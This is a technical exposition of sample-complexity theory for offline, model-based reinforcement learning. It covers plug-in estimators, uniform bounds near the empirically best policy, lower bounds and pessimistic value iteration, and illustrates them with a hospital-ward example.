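To use the cancellation, we need an exact expression for the error. We can imagine a patient who moves between conditions according to the fitted model for the first few nights and the true probabilities after that. The target policy's value is v^π if no nights follow the fitted model and v̂^π if all of them do, still assuming that the rewards and starting distribution are known.

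Now compare two such mixtures that differ only in night t. Both reach day t with the same visiting probabilities, d̂_t^π, and both earn the true future value from day t + 1 onwards. The difference between them comes entirely from that one night's transition probabilities. Adding up the differences for all nights, and a similar term for the starting distribution, gives

v̂^π − v^π = Σ_s [d̂_1(s) − d_1(s)] · V_1^π(s) + Σ_(t<H) Σ_(s,a) d̂_t^π(s,a) · Σ_(s′) [P̂_t(s′|s,a) − P_t(s′|s,a)] · V_(t+1)^π(s′).

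This equation holds exactly. Each term multiplies the transition error at one step by the true future value. As Yin and colleagues note, the policy's choices up to step t affect only the weights d̂_t^π, and its later choices affect only the future value.

In the two-day example, suppose 70% of patients are well after X, not the fitted 80%, and all the other fitted numbers are right. The true value is then 0.98, so the estimate of 1.02 is too high by 0.04. The identity gives the same figure, since 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. The simulation lemma, with H = 2 and ε_P = 0.2, allows an error of up to 0.8. If well and sick patients had the same future value, the wrong transition probability would cause no error.

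The identity also removes the remaining factor of S. For a given pair, the sum over next states s′ is the average future value of the recorded next states minus its expectation, which is the error of a single average regardless of the number of states. For example, the ward's rarest combination is expected to have five records in a log of 1,000 episodes. With five records, at least 15 of its fitted transition probabilities are zero, but the average of the five future values is an unbiased estimate of the expected future value.

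*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about learning a policy when rewards are discounted. The plug-in approach can succeed with far fewer samples than the model has transition probabilities, even if the fitted model as a whole is badly wrong.

If we read the log one day at a time, for all patients together, each new term also has expected value zero given everything read so far. After day t, the counts n_t(s,a) and the weights d̂_t^π are fixed. The future value V_(t+1)^π is fixed too, because it depends only on the true process and a policy chosen in advance. Only the next states are still unknown, and each is drawn from the true transition probabilities.

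A running total of this kind is a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The terms may depend on each other, but they are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. This argument fails for a policy chosen from the log, because V_(t+1)^π then depends on the same next states.

### Pairs with too few records

The argument has a gap when a pair has no records at some step. All the pair's fitted transition probabilities are then zero, so the model drops patients who reach it, along with their future rewards. The error for that pair no longer averages zero.

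The proof avoids this problem with an artificial estimator, ṽ^π. It uses the fitted transition probabilities and rewards for every pair that has at least half its expected number of records, and the true ones for every other pair. Nobody could compute ṽ^π in practice, but it is unbiased and usually equals the real estimator.

A Chernoff bound limits how often the two estimators differ. The probability that a given pair has less than half its expected records is at most e^(−n·d_m/8). For the ward, summing this over 1,000 combinations of condition, treatment and day gives at most 1,000 × e^(−n/1600), which is below 0.05 once n reaches about 16,000. With that many episodes, the two estimators agree with probability at least 95%. This holds for all policies at once because the counts depend only on the logging policy.

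### From H⁴S² to H²

Given the first t days of the log, the variance of the term for step t is

Σ_(s,a) [ d̂_t^π(s,a)² / n_t(s,a) ] · Var[ V_(t+1)^π(s′) | s, a ].

Every count is at least n·d_m/2, apart from the rare logs in which ṽ^π and v̂^π differ. The square of a probability is at most the probability itself. If we also replace the fitted visiting probabilities by the true ones, which has a cost discussed below, the variance is at most 2/(n·d_m) times

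E_π[ Var( V_(t+1)^π(s′) | s, a ) ],

the average uncertainty about a patient's future value that a single night adds under the target policy.

The sum of these H uncertainties is at most of order H², even though each can be of order H² and bounding them separately gives H³. Suppose the ward forecasts one patient's total score and updates the forecast every day. The updates are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total score, which is at most 25 for a total between 0 and 10. Bounding each update separately would give 71, because it allows for the largest possible surprise at every update, which no patient can have. Yin and Wang describe this observation as folklore among researchers.

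Freedman's inequality turns the bound on the variances into a bound that holds with high probability. If no single term of a martingale exceeds M, and the conditional variances always sum to at most σ², then

P( |sum of the terms| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·e^(−ε² / (2σ² + 2Mε/3)).

Here σ² is of order H²/(n·d_m), and M is of order H/√(n·d_m). The limit M itself holds only with high probability, so a fully rigorous proof needs a slightly weaker version of the inequality. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is of order H/√(n·d_m), and the episode complexity for a fixed policy is

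H² / (d_m ε²).

For the ward, that is 2 million episodes, 40,000 times fewer than the simulation lemma requires for the same estimator. Using the variances matters because the bound from Azuma's inequality, the martingale version of Hoeffding's, depends only on the largest size of each term and would give H³/(d_m ε²), or 20 million episodes.

Yin and Wang had already shown that a modified estimator achieves the H² rate with high probability. They split the log into parts, fitted a model to each part and averaged the resulting independent estimates. This leaves the analyst with many models, each fitted to little data, and no obvious choice of which to use when searching for a better policy. The martingale proof by Yin and colleagues works for a single model fitted to the whole log.

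The factor 1/d_m describes the worst case. For a particular target policy and a known starting distribution, the variance of the plug-in estimate in a large log is close to 1/n times

Σ_t Σ_(s,a) [ d_t^π(s,a)² / d_t^μ(s,a) ] · Var[ r_t + V_(t+1)^π(s′) | s, a ].

This matches the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator, so no other method does better in large samples without further assumptions. If the target policy visits every pair as often as the logging policy does, the sum for the ward is at most 25, and 2,500 episodes give a standard error of 0.1. Evaluating a policy takes close to 2 million episodes only if the policy relies heavily on the rarest pairs.

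### The lower-order term

Replacing the fitted visiting probabilities by the true ones adds a second term to the bound. The fitted probabilities can be off by order √(H/(n·d_m)), and the proof allows for an error of this size in all S × A pairs at every step. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the fixed-policy bound of Yin and colleagues is

|v̂^π − v^π| ≤ H/√(n·d_m) + H²√(SA)/(n·d_m).

The second term is called lower-order because it shrinks like 1/n, while the first shrinks like 1/√n. In a large enough log it is negligible, and papers usually leave it out when they state an episode complexity. But it is smaller than the first term only when n·d_m exceeds H²SA. On the ward, that means more than 10,000 expected records of the rarest combination, or a log of more than 2 million episodes. The number of episodes that brings each term down to ε by itself is:

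| Target error ε | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 200 million | 20 million |

With 2 million episodes, each of the two terms equals the ward's target of 0.1, so the bound on the error is 0.2. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 5.2 million episodes. For larger target errors, the second term dominates. A hospital that accepts an error of 1 point out of 10 would need about 274,000 episodes to bring the bound down to 1, nearly 14 times the estimate H²/(d_m ε²).

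Much of this term may come from the proof rather than the estimator. Yin and Wang also bound the average squared error, and in the simplified form of that result, the H² rate applies once the log has on the order of H records of every pair. For the ward, that means tens of records per pair rather than 10,000. However, a bound on average squared error limits rare, large mistakes less tightly than a high-probability bound does. In the related problem of learning a policy with discounted rewards, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound with the optimal rate for every possible ε, with no minimum log size.

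Wang and colleagues found that confidence intervals for the plug-in estimate can miss the true value too often when the log is small. Their method generates artificial logs from the fitted model and measures how much the estimate varies between them. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid next to a cliff, and the logging policy differed from the target policy. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 72 of 100 repetitions with 50 episodes, 86 with 100 episodes, and 95 with 500 episodes.

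A likely reason is that a pair missing from the real log is also missing from every artificial one, so the error it causes doesn't appear in them. Resampling whole episodes from the real log gave 93% coverage with 50 episodes, but the intervals averaged over 900 points wide, compared with about 3.5 points at 500 episodes.

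## Bounds for policies close to the empirically best one

A hospital that searches its log for a better policy will deploy only one, and that one will have a high estimated value. If the estimate for a bad policy is off by a whole point but still far below the highest estimates, the error does not affect the choice. A fixed-policy bound already covers the truly best policy π*, so a learner needs uniform accuracy only for the policies its search might return.

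Under time-varying dynamics, a union bound can extend the fixed-policy guarantee to all A^(HS) deterministic policies. The logarithm of their number is HS·log A. Ignoring the factor log A, the episode complexity therefore rises from H²/(d_m ε²) to H³S/(d_m ε²), or 400 million for the ward. Yin and colleagues proved that H³/(d_m ε²) episodes, or 20 million, are enough if the bound only has to cover policies close to the empirically best one.

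### The local policy class

A planner is a program that computes a good policy for a known model, and here it is run as if the fitted model were correct. It works backwards from day 10, where it picks the treatment with the highest average score in each condition. For day 9, it picks the treatment with the highest average score plus expected day-10 value, and so on back to day 1. The result is the empirically best policy π̂*, which has the highest estimated value from every state at every step.

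For a given optimisation error ε_opt, the local policy class contains every policy π, deterministic or randomised, for which

|V̂_t^π(s) − V̂_t^(π̂*)(s)| ≤ ε_opt for every state s and step t.

This definition measures closeness in estimated value because an analyst can compute both policies' estimated values from the log and check whether a policy belongs to the class. This would not be possible for a class centred on π*, which is unknown. Yin and Wang give another reason for not comparing actions. Policies with similar actions have similar values, but policies with very different actions can also have the same value. For example, if two treatments work equally well for a common condition, switching between them changes the care of many patients without changing the policy's value.

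The gap must be small in every state, which is stricter than requiring a small total gap. Suppose 1% of patients arrive in a rare condition, and a policy gives them a first treatment that lowers their estimated value by 5 points. The policy's total estimated value falls by only 0.05, but its gap in that condition is 5, so the policy is outside the class for any ε_opt below 5.

A policy can lose a little estimated value every day and still belong to the class. Suppose doctors replace some of the planner's treatments with cheaper ones, and each replacement lowers the estimated future value by at most 0.015 points. Over ten days the losses add up to at most 0.15, so a policy with any combination of these replacements is in the class with ε_opt = 0.16.

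An ordinary uniform bound requires a policy class fixed before seeing the data. The local class depends on the log, because a different log could produce a different π̂* with different neighbours. The bound for the local class allows for this by guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates from a log are accurate for every policy in that log's own local class.

### The bound and its conditions

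Let Q_t^π(s,a) be the expected total reward from step t onwards if the state is s, the action is a, and π acts from the next step. Yin and colleagues assume that ε_opt is at most √H/S and that n is at least of order H² log(HSA/δ)/d_m. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the local class satisfies

|Q̂_1^π(s,a) − Q_1^π(s,a)| ≤ c · √( H³ log(HSA/δ) / (n·d_m) )

for every starting state and first action, where c is a constant. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives the episode complexity of H³/(d_m ε²). The estimate is accurate for patients in each starting condition separately, as well as on average.

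For the ward, √H/S is about 0.16. The minimum log size, H²/d_m, is 20,000 episodes, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. H³/(d_m ε²) is larger than this whenever ε is below √H, about 3.2 points out of 10, so the condition on n matters only for very rough estimates.

Unlike the fixed-policy bound for the plug-in estimator, this bound has no second term that dominates in small logs. For an error of 1 point, the second term pushed the fixed-policy requirement up to about 274,000 episodes. The bound for the local class gives 200,000. Its proof also works for a policy fixed in advance, so at this precision the theory charges nothing extra for covering the whole neighbourhood of π̂*. (Both figures leave out constants, so the difference between them means little.)

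### Why later values are independent of earlier transitions

Assume that the average rewards and the starting distribution are known. The proof uses a mirror image of the error identity for a fixed policy, with true visiting probabilities and estimated future values:

v̂^π − v^π = Σ_(t<H) Σ_(s,a) d_t^π(s,a) · Σ_(s′) [P̂_t(s′|s,a) − P_t(s′|s,a)] · V̂_(t+1)^π(s′).

The visiting probabilities at each step sum to 1 under every policy, so the error from step t is at most the largest inner sum at that step, whatever policy the planner returns. The proof still needs a bound on the inner sum for each combination of state, action and step that holds even though the estimated future values depend on the log.

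The fitted probabilities P̂_7 come from moves between day 7 and day 8. The planner computes V̂_8^(π̂*) backwards from day 10. Under time-varying dynamics, it uses only records from day 8 onwards, both to choose π̂*'s treatments for those days and to estimate their value. We can therefore treat V̂_8^(π̂*) as a function fixed before anyone saw the day-7 records, even though the planner derived it from the same log.

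For a given pair with N records, the inner sum is then the average of N independent numbers minus its expectation. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but uses the variance, limits it to about

√( Var[ V̂_(t+1)^(π̂*)(s′) | s, a ] / N ) + H/N.

The union bound now need only cover the ward's 1,000 combinations of condition, treatment and day. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(1,000/0.05), or 9.9, compared with about 325 for a union bound over all 5^200 deterministic policies.

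The number of patients in each condition on day 8 depends on what happened the night before, so the day-8 counts still carry some information about the day-7 moves. Yin and colleagues remove this dependence by trimming the log. They let N be the smallest number of records for any combination and keep only the first N records of each. Their theorem is therefore strictly about a plug-in estimator that discards some of the data. In a ward log of 1,000 episodes, it would keep about five records or fewer per combination, out of an average of ten.

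N is also random and depends on the transitions, so treating it as given is not fully rigorous. Applying the inequality to every possible value of N from 1 to n fixes this and adds only a logarithmic factor.

### Adding up the steps

For one patient, the variances over the H steps add up to at most order H². The proof has to add the standard deviations instead, because it takes the absolute value of the error at each step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most of order √(H · H²), or H^1.5. With N of order n·d_m, the error is of order H^1.5/√(n·d_m), compared with H/√(n·d_m) for a policy fixed in advance.

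On the ward, the total variance is at most 25, so the ten standard deviations add up to at most √250, or 15.8. For a fixed policy, the corresponding bound is √25, or 5, because errors from different nights are uncorrelated and partly cancel. A planner undermines this cancellation by favouring overestimated treatments at every step, as in the earlier example where the treatments had no effect.

The condition on n arises because Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the estimated future values, while the limit of H² applies to the variance of the true ones. Replacing one with the other adds a term, so the error at step t is at most the main term plus about 4√(log(HSA/δ)/N) times the sum of the errors at later steps. Working back from the last step, the error stays within a constant factor of the main term if N is at least 64·H²·log(HSA/δ). Since N is about n·d_m, this sets the minimum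 n.

### From the empirically best policy to its neighbours

A policy close to π̂* may depend on the log in any way. For example, doctors could choose its day-8 treatments after studying the logged day-7 transitions, so its estimated future values need not be independent of those transitions. However, these values are within ε_opt of those for π̂*.

The proof therefore splits V̂^π into V̂^(π̂*), which the argument above covers, and a remainder of at most ε_opt. The remainder multiplies the errors in a pair's fitted transition probabilities. Yin and colleagues bound each of the S probabilities separately, so their total error is at most of order S/√N. Over H steps, the remainder contributes at most

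ε_opt · H · S/√N.

This is no larger than the main error of H^1.5/√N if ε_opt is at most √H/S, which is the condition in the theorem.

The condition is stricter than necessary. The total error in a pair's transition probabilities is of order √(S/N), and using this relaxes the condition to √(H/S), or 0.71 for the ward. Yin and Wang use the sharper bound in their paper on fixed dynamics, but the step works equally well for time-varying dynamics.

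### Fixed dynamics and the absorbing state

With fixed dynamics, the analyst pools records from all days. The estimated future value on day 8 then depends on the same fitted probabilities, which are based partly on the moves recorded after day 7, so it is no longer independent of those moves. Not pooling would avoid this problem but give only the H³ rate.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) solves a similar problem in another setting. It replaces the log with a simulator that returns a random next state for any requested state-action pair. Episodes never end, and each reward counts for γ times as much as one a step earlier, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. The same transitions apply at every step, so every estimated value depends on all of them.

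A naive uniform bound in this setting grows with S². A 2013 analysis by Azar and colleagues reduced this to S, but only for errors ε below 1/√((1 − γ)S). With 20 states and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, that limit is 0.71 on a scale of 10. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound for errors up to 1/√(1 − γ), or 3.2 in this example, which requires SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples up to logarithmic factors.

The method alters the fitted model one state at a time. It makes the chosen state s absorbing, so an agent that reaches s stays there forever and earns a fixed reward u at every step. The optimal values in the altered model do not depend on any recorded transition out of s, so they are independent of P̂(·|s,a), and Bernstein's inequality applies again.

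The alteration leaves every value unchanged if u gives s the same value it had in the fitted model, because the values of other states depend on s only through the value of s.

The correct u depends on the logged data, so using it directly would bring the dependence back. The proof therefore fixes a grid of possible values for u in advance, applies the inequality to every grid point, and then uses the point closest to the correct u. A grid of 100 points adds only ln 100, or about 4.6, to the logarithm.

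With a finite horizon, the value of s depends on how many days are left, so the absorbing state needs a separate reward for each day. A grid with 100 values for each of the ward's ten days has 100^10 combinations, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 46. In general, covering H rewards instead of one makes the logarithm H times as large, which raises the episode complexity from H² back to H³. Cui and Yang encountered this problem in 2020 and conjectured that absorbing models were unsuitable for finite horizons with fixed dynamics.

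### A single absorbing model

Yin and Wang disproved the conjecture by replacing the grid with one sequence of rewards. Let V_t*(s) be the highest true value that any policy can achieve from state s at step t. In their absorbing model, s pays

u_t = V_t*(s) − V_(t+1)*(s)

at step t. For example, if a condition is worth 2.1 points from day 8, 1.5 from day 9 and 0.8 on day 10, the absorbing state pays 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on those days. From each day onwards, the payments add up to the true value. They are never negative, because with fixed dynamics an extra day cannot lower the best achievable total.

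An analyst cannot compute these quantities, but the proof only requires that they exist. They do not depend on the log, so the proof does not need a union bound over a grid.

In the altered model, s has its true value instead of its fitted value, which shifts the other values. The shift is at most 2H times the largest error in the estimated best values, and even a crude bound shows that this error shrinks like 1/√N. The shift multiplies a transition error that also shrinks like 1/√N, so their product shrinks like 1/N and adds only a lower-order term.

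The main error is again of order H^1.5/√N. But pooling gives each pair about n·H·d_m records instead of n·d_m, where d_m is now an average over steps, so the error falls to H/√(n·d_m) and the episode complexity to H²/(d_m ε²). The saved factor of H comes entirely from the additional records, since the errors from different steps still do not cancel.

The full bound requires ε_opt to be at most √(H/S), and n to be at least of order H log(HSA/δ)/d_m. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

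|Q̂_1^π(s,a) − Q_1^π(s,a)| ≤ H/√(n·d_m) + H^2.5·√S/(n·d_m).

The second term is larger than the first when n·d_m is below H³S. For the ward, that means fewer than 20,000 expected records per step of the rarest pair, or fewer than 4 million episodes. At 4 million, each term is 0.07 and the bound is 0.14. With d_m = 0.005 under both definitions, the ward needs the following numbers of episodes:

| Target error ε | Time-varying dynamics | Fixed dynamics, first term only | Fixed dynamics, both terms |
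|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 370,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 million | 2 million | 6.4 million |
| 0.01 | 2 billion | 200 million | 250 million |

For an error of 1 point, the bound for fixed dynamics requires more episodes than the bound for time-varying dynamics. Fixed dynamics cannot actually make the problem harder, because an analyst can always leave the days unpooled and use the other bound. Yin and Wang say they could not remove the extra factor of √(HS) from the second term.

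Later work improved such terms. Chen, Chi and colleagues write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that much of the earlier theory was sharp only above an enormous sample size. Methods based on a fitted model now reach the optimal rate with simulators, active experimentation and logged data, even when samples are very scarce. This holds for several major versions of the Markov decision process, but not yet all.

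### Why no method can learn with fewer episodes

Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order H³/(d_m ε²) for learning a policy under time-varying dynamics. They constructed a problem that contains many bandit problems, in each of which a learner has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. If one of A machines wins with probability 1/2 + τ and the others with probability 1/2, finding the better machine takes on the order of A/τ² plays.

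In medical terms, nearly every patient in the construction starts in one of S − 2 ordinary conditions. On each of the first H days, the patient stays in that condition with probability 1 − 1/H, and otherwise recovers or deteriorates permanently. Such a change is a recovery with probability 1/2, but for each condition and day, one treatment raises this probability to 1/2 + τ. The learner doesn't know which treatment does this. For another H days, nothing changes and recovered patients earn a reward of 1 per day.

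Each of the roughly HS combinations of condition and day is a separate bandit problem that gives no information about the others. A patient recovers or deteriorates at most once, so each episode provides at most one sample from one of these problems. Solving most of them therefore takes on the order of HSA/τ² episodes.

A learner that fails on a constant share of them lowers the probability of recovery by order τ. Recovery is worth about H points, so the loss is of order Hτ. To keep the loss below ε, the learner has to detect differences of τ = ε/H, which takes

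HSA/τ² = H³SA/ε²

episodes. (The published proof assigns the factors of H differently but arrives at the same total.) With the ward's numbers, the learner has to distinguish a 51% chance of recovery from a 50% chance. That takes about 10,000 plays for each of five treatments in each of 200 combinations, or 10 million episodes.

To make the bound depend on d_m, Yin and colleagues add a choice at the start. One action leads to the problem above, and the other leads to a dead end with no rewards and nothing to learn. The logging policy takes the first action in only a fraction d_m·SA/2 of the episodes. Dividing the bound for the problem above by this fraction gives H³/(d_m ε²), up to a constant. The result holds for every d_m up to 1/(SA) and for small enough ε. It assumes that the log covers every state-action pair, and the rates change when the log covers only the pairs that one good policy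 visits.

The lower bound also applies to uniform evaluation. If an estimator had a uniform error well below H^1.5/√(n·d_m), a learner could choose the policy with the highest estimate, and its value would be within twice that error of the best policy's value, which the lower bound rules out.

For the plug-in estimator, the extra factor of H comes from evaluating the empirically best policy, which depends on the data. The estimator's error for π*, which does not depend on the data, is only of order H/√(n·d_m) in a large log. On the hardest problems, its error for the empirically best policy must therefore be of order H^1.5/√(n·d_m), so evaluating that policy to the same accuracy takes H times as many episodes as evaluating a policy fixed in advance. No better proof can remove this difference.

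With fixed dynamics, the same treatment can be best every day, so there are about S bandit problems instead of HS. This suggests a rate of H²/(d_m ε²), and Yin, Bai and Wang proved a lower bound of that order in 2021. The first term of Yin and Wang's upper bound matches it.

### Any accurate planner will do

Suppose a planner returns a policy π̂ in the local class, with ε_opt at most √H/S. Yin and colleagues combine the bounds for π* and π̂ to show that, under time-varying dynamics,

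v^(π*) − v^π̂ ≤ c · √( H³ log(HSA/δ) / (n·d_m) ) + ε_opt.

The first part matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on how the planner works, so an analyst can use any standard planning algorithm, stop it early, or adjust its result by hand. The ward is small enough to plan exactly, with only about 18,000 multiplications, so ε_opt is zero. In larger problems, stopping early can save a lot of computing time.

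Earlier algorithms with optimal rates needed separate data for each round of planning. A 2021 algorithm, the first to reach the rate H²/(d_m ε²) for logged data with fixed dynamics, splits the log into batches. Model-based planning instead fits a model to the whole log and then plans using only that model.

The optimisation error ε_opt is added to the bound of Yin and colleagues with a coefficient of 1, whereas in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues it is multiplied by 9/(1 − γ). With 1/(1 − γ) = 10, an ε_opt of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first bound and 0.9 to the second. However, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues sets no upper limit on ε_opt.

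Methods that learn values without fitting a model use less memory, but Chen and colleagues report that many classical ones, including standard forms of Q-learning, need more data than the optimal rate requires in some regimes. They list as an open problem whether any such method can reach the optimal rate in every regime and still save memory.

A fitted model can also be used for several goals, because the transition probabilities stay the same and only the rewards differ. A hospital may want one policy that maximises comfort and another that shortens stays. Yin and Wang show that with fixed dynamics and K known reward functions, the log(HSA/δ) term in the bound increases by log K. For K = 100 on the ward, it rises from 9.9 to 14.5, so the hospital needs about half as many episodes again. A guarantee for every possible reward function requires an additional factor of S in the number of episodes.

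### A simulation with growing horizons

Yin and colleagues tested the dependence on H in a small simulation with two states and two actions. One action keeps the system in its current state. The other moves it at random, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 from one state, and 1/4 and 3/4 from the other. Which state has which probabilities changes from step to step, as do the rewards, which are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The logging policy picks each action half the time. For each horizon H, Yin and colleagues generated 100 logs of 2,048 episodes and computed the empirically best policy for each log.

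The evaluation error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to H, while the loss from deploying the empirically best policy grew like H^1.5. Both match the theory, since at a fixed n the error scales with the square root of the episode complexity, which is H² for the first and H³ for the second.

The simulation uses the loss as a stand-in for the uniform error, because at H = 1,000 there are 2^2000 deterministic policies, too many to evaluate one by one. The loss gives only a lower bound, since the largest error over all policies is at least half the loss. Yin and colleagues also measured the evaluation error of the empirically best policy, which is closer to what the local bound limits. This error grew more slowly than H^1.5, and they explain that their example is not the hardest one for this quantity. The simulation has only two states, so it also cannot test the claim that the factor S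 disappears.

The bound is far too pessimistic in this example. If episodes start in either state with equal probability, every state-action pair appears in at least a sixth of them at each step, so n·d_m is about 340. The theorem requires n·d_m to be at least of order H². Even ignoring the constant and the logarithm, this condition fails once H exceeds about 18. At H = 1,000, the formula H^1.5/√(n·d_m) gives about 1,700, which is more than the largest possible total reward. The measured loss was about 0.1% of the best policy's value, or at most 1.1 points.

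## When the data do not cover every policy

The uniform bounds so far have the same width for every policy, and the rarest state-action pair determines that width. With d_m = 0.005, 20 million ward episodes reduce the bound for policies close to the empirically best one to 0.1. Suppose instead that one combination of condition, treatment and day has a probability of one in 10 million, while the other 999 have about as many records as before. Then n·d_m is 2, and H^1.5/√(n·d_m) is about 22. This is more than twice the largest possible value, so the bound is useless even for policies that never use the rare treatment.

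If the logging policy never uses a treatment, no estimator can guarantee accurate values for every policy that does. Suppose every patient arrives in the same condition, and nobody in the log receives treatment 5 on day 1. In one possible hospital, patients who start with treatment 5 score 1 every day. In another, they score 0 every day. The two hospitals produce the same logs, but a policy that starts with treatment 5 is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second. Any estimate is off by at least 5 in one of them, and always answering 5, without any data, has the same worst-case error.

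A useful bound with the same width for every policy therefore needs all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover what every policy in the class would visit. Real logs often lack it, for example because doctors avoid treatments they expect to do harm. Learning a good policy requires less coverage. Single-policy coverage, where the data cover what one good policy would visit, can be enough if the learner accounts for how uncertain each estimate is.

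### A separate width for each policy

Let b(π) be a width that may differ between policies, and suppose that

P( |v̂^π − v^π| ≤ b(π) for every π in Π ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is still a uniform bound, since it holds for all policies at once, but a poorly recorded policy no longer widens the interval for the others. Pessimism chooses the policy π̂ with the highest lower confidence bound, v̂^π − b(π). Its loss compared with the best policy π* is

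v^(π*) − v^π̂ ≤ v^(π*) − [v̂^π̂ − b(π̂)] ≤ v^(π*) − [v̂^(π*) − b(π*)] ≤ 2b(π*).

The first step replaces the value of π̂ with its lower bound. The second holds because no policy has a higher lower bound than π̂, and the third because v̂^(π*) is at most b(π*) below v^(π*). If all the widths equal Δ, the rule picks the empirically best policy and the limit is 2Δ, as before.

The derivation never uses the fact that π* is the best policy, so v^π̂ is at least v^π − 2b(π) for every policy π in the class. As Jiang and Xie point out, this means the guarantee can be useful even if the log doesn't cover the best policy, as long as it covers another good one.

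Suppose an analyst must choose between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The log contains 1,000 trials of the first, with an average reward of 0.6, and a single trial of the second, with a reward of 1. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the two actions, at δ = 0.05, give a width of √(ln 80/(2N)) for an action with N trials, which is 0.047 for the first action and 1.48 for the second. The second action has the higher estimate, but its lower bound is below zero, while the first action's is 0.553. A pessimistic analyst therefore chooses the first. If that is the better action, the loss is zero. If the second action's true mean reward is 0.9, the loss is about 0.3, and the guarantee of 2b(π*) = 2.96 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

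The widths must hold for all policies at once because the first step of the derivation uses the lower bound of π̂, which the learner picked from the data. Suppose the first action's true mean is also 0.6, and there are 1,000 alternatives, each with a true mean of 0.5 and ten trials that return 0 or 1. In 62% of logs, at least one alternative returns 1 in all ten trials. If each width is computed for a single action fixed in advance, it is 0.043 for the first action, which has 1,000 trials, and 0.43 for each alternative. The lucky alternative then has a lower bound of 0.57, compared with 0.557 for the first action, so the learner picks the alternative, whose true mean is 0.1 lower. This loss exceeds the inequality's bound of 0.086. A union bound over all 1,001 actions increases the widths to 0.073 and 0.73. The lower bounds are then 0.527 and 0.27, and the learner picks the first action.

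Only the lower bounds need to hold simultaneously, since a fixed-policy bound is again enough for π*.

Pessimism isn't the only reasonable rule. Jiang and Xie note that maximising the guaranteed value differs from minimising the largest possible loss. In the example with two actions, the first is worth between 0.553 and 0.647, and the second between 0 and 1. Always choosing the first action could lose up to 0.45. Choosing the second with probability 0.41 reduces the largest possible expected loss to 0.26, but lowers the guaranteed value from 0.553 to 0.33. A hospital that must not do worse than its current care would presumably prefer to maximise the guaranteed value.

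### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

With 5^200 deterministic policies, the analyst cannot compute b(π) for each one. When there are few enough states to list, a planner can do the equivalent by subtracting a penalty for every state-action pair as it works backwards. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* analyses a method of this kind called VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It fits transition probabilities by counting, as the plug-in estimator does, and assumes that the rewards are known. Starting on the last day, it computes

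L_t(s,a) = max{ r_t(s,a) + Σ_(s′) P̂_t(s′|s,a)·L_(t+1)(s′) − b_t(s,a), 0 },

where L_(t+1)(s′) is the highest L_(t+1)(s′,a′) over all actions a′. The policy takes the action with the highest L_t(s,a) in each state.

The penalty comes from Bernstein's inequality:

b_t(s,a) = min{ √( c·ℓ·Var̂[L_(t+1)] / n_t(s,a) ) + c·H·ℓ / n_t(s,a), H }.

Here ℓ is a logarithmic factor, c is a constant, and Var̂ is the variance under the fitted transition probabilities. A pair without records has a penalty of H, so its lower bound is zero.

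In the earlier example with two days, two conditions and 100 patients, suppose two more sick patients received a new treatment Z on day 1, scored 0.4 and were both well the next day. Without penalties, Z has an estimated value of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, compared with 1.06 for Y and 1.02 for X, so the planner chooses Z. If we subtract a simplified penalty of 1/√N for each pair with N records, the best lower bounds on day 2 are 0.72 for well patients and 0.32 for sick ones. On day 1, they are 0.74 for Y, 0.70 for X and 0.41 for Z, so the planner chooses Y.

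If every penalty is at least as large as the error it has to cover, each L_t(s) is a true lower bound on the value of the chosen policy from that state onwards. On the last day this is immediate, and each earlier day follows from the next. As in the proof for policies close to the empirically best one, a union bound over the ward's 1,000 combinations of condition, treatment and day is enough. The loss is then at most twice the expected total penalty that the best policy would incur over an episode:

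v^(π*) − v^π̂ ≤ 2 · Σ_t Σ_(s,a) d_t^(π*)(s,a) · b_t(s,a).

This is the pessimism inequality with b(π*) equal to that expected total. Planning does not require knowing π* or how often it visits each pair.

For the proof, the algorithm splits the log into two halves. It uses one half to decide how many transitions to keep from each state and step, then draws that many at random from the other half. This makes the transitions it keeps almost independent of how many it keeps. Earlier versions split the log into H parts, one for each step.

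### How many episodes single-policy coverage requires

The coverage coefficient C* measures how much more often the best policy visits a pair than the logging policy does, in the worst case:

C* = the largest d_t^(π*)(s,a) / d_t^μ(s,a), over all t, s and a.

It is 1 if the logging policy is the best policy, and infinite if the best policy visits a pair that the logging policy never visits. Pairs that the best policy never visits don't affect it.

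The rate follows from the total penalty. A pair has about n·d_t^μ(s,a) records, so its expected contribution to the main part of the penalty is about

d_t^(π*)(s,a) · √( Var / (n·d_t^μ(s,a)) ) ≤ √(C*/n) · √( d_t^(π*)(s,a) · Var ).

A deterministic best policy uses one action per state and step, so there are at most HS such terms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most √(C*/n) · √(HS) times the square root of the total variance. That total is of order H², as for a fixed policy, so the loss is of order √(H³SC*/n), and the episode complexity is

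H³SC* / ε².

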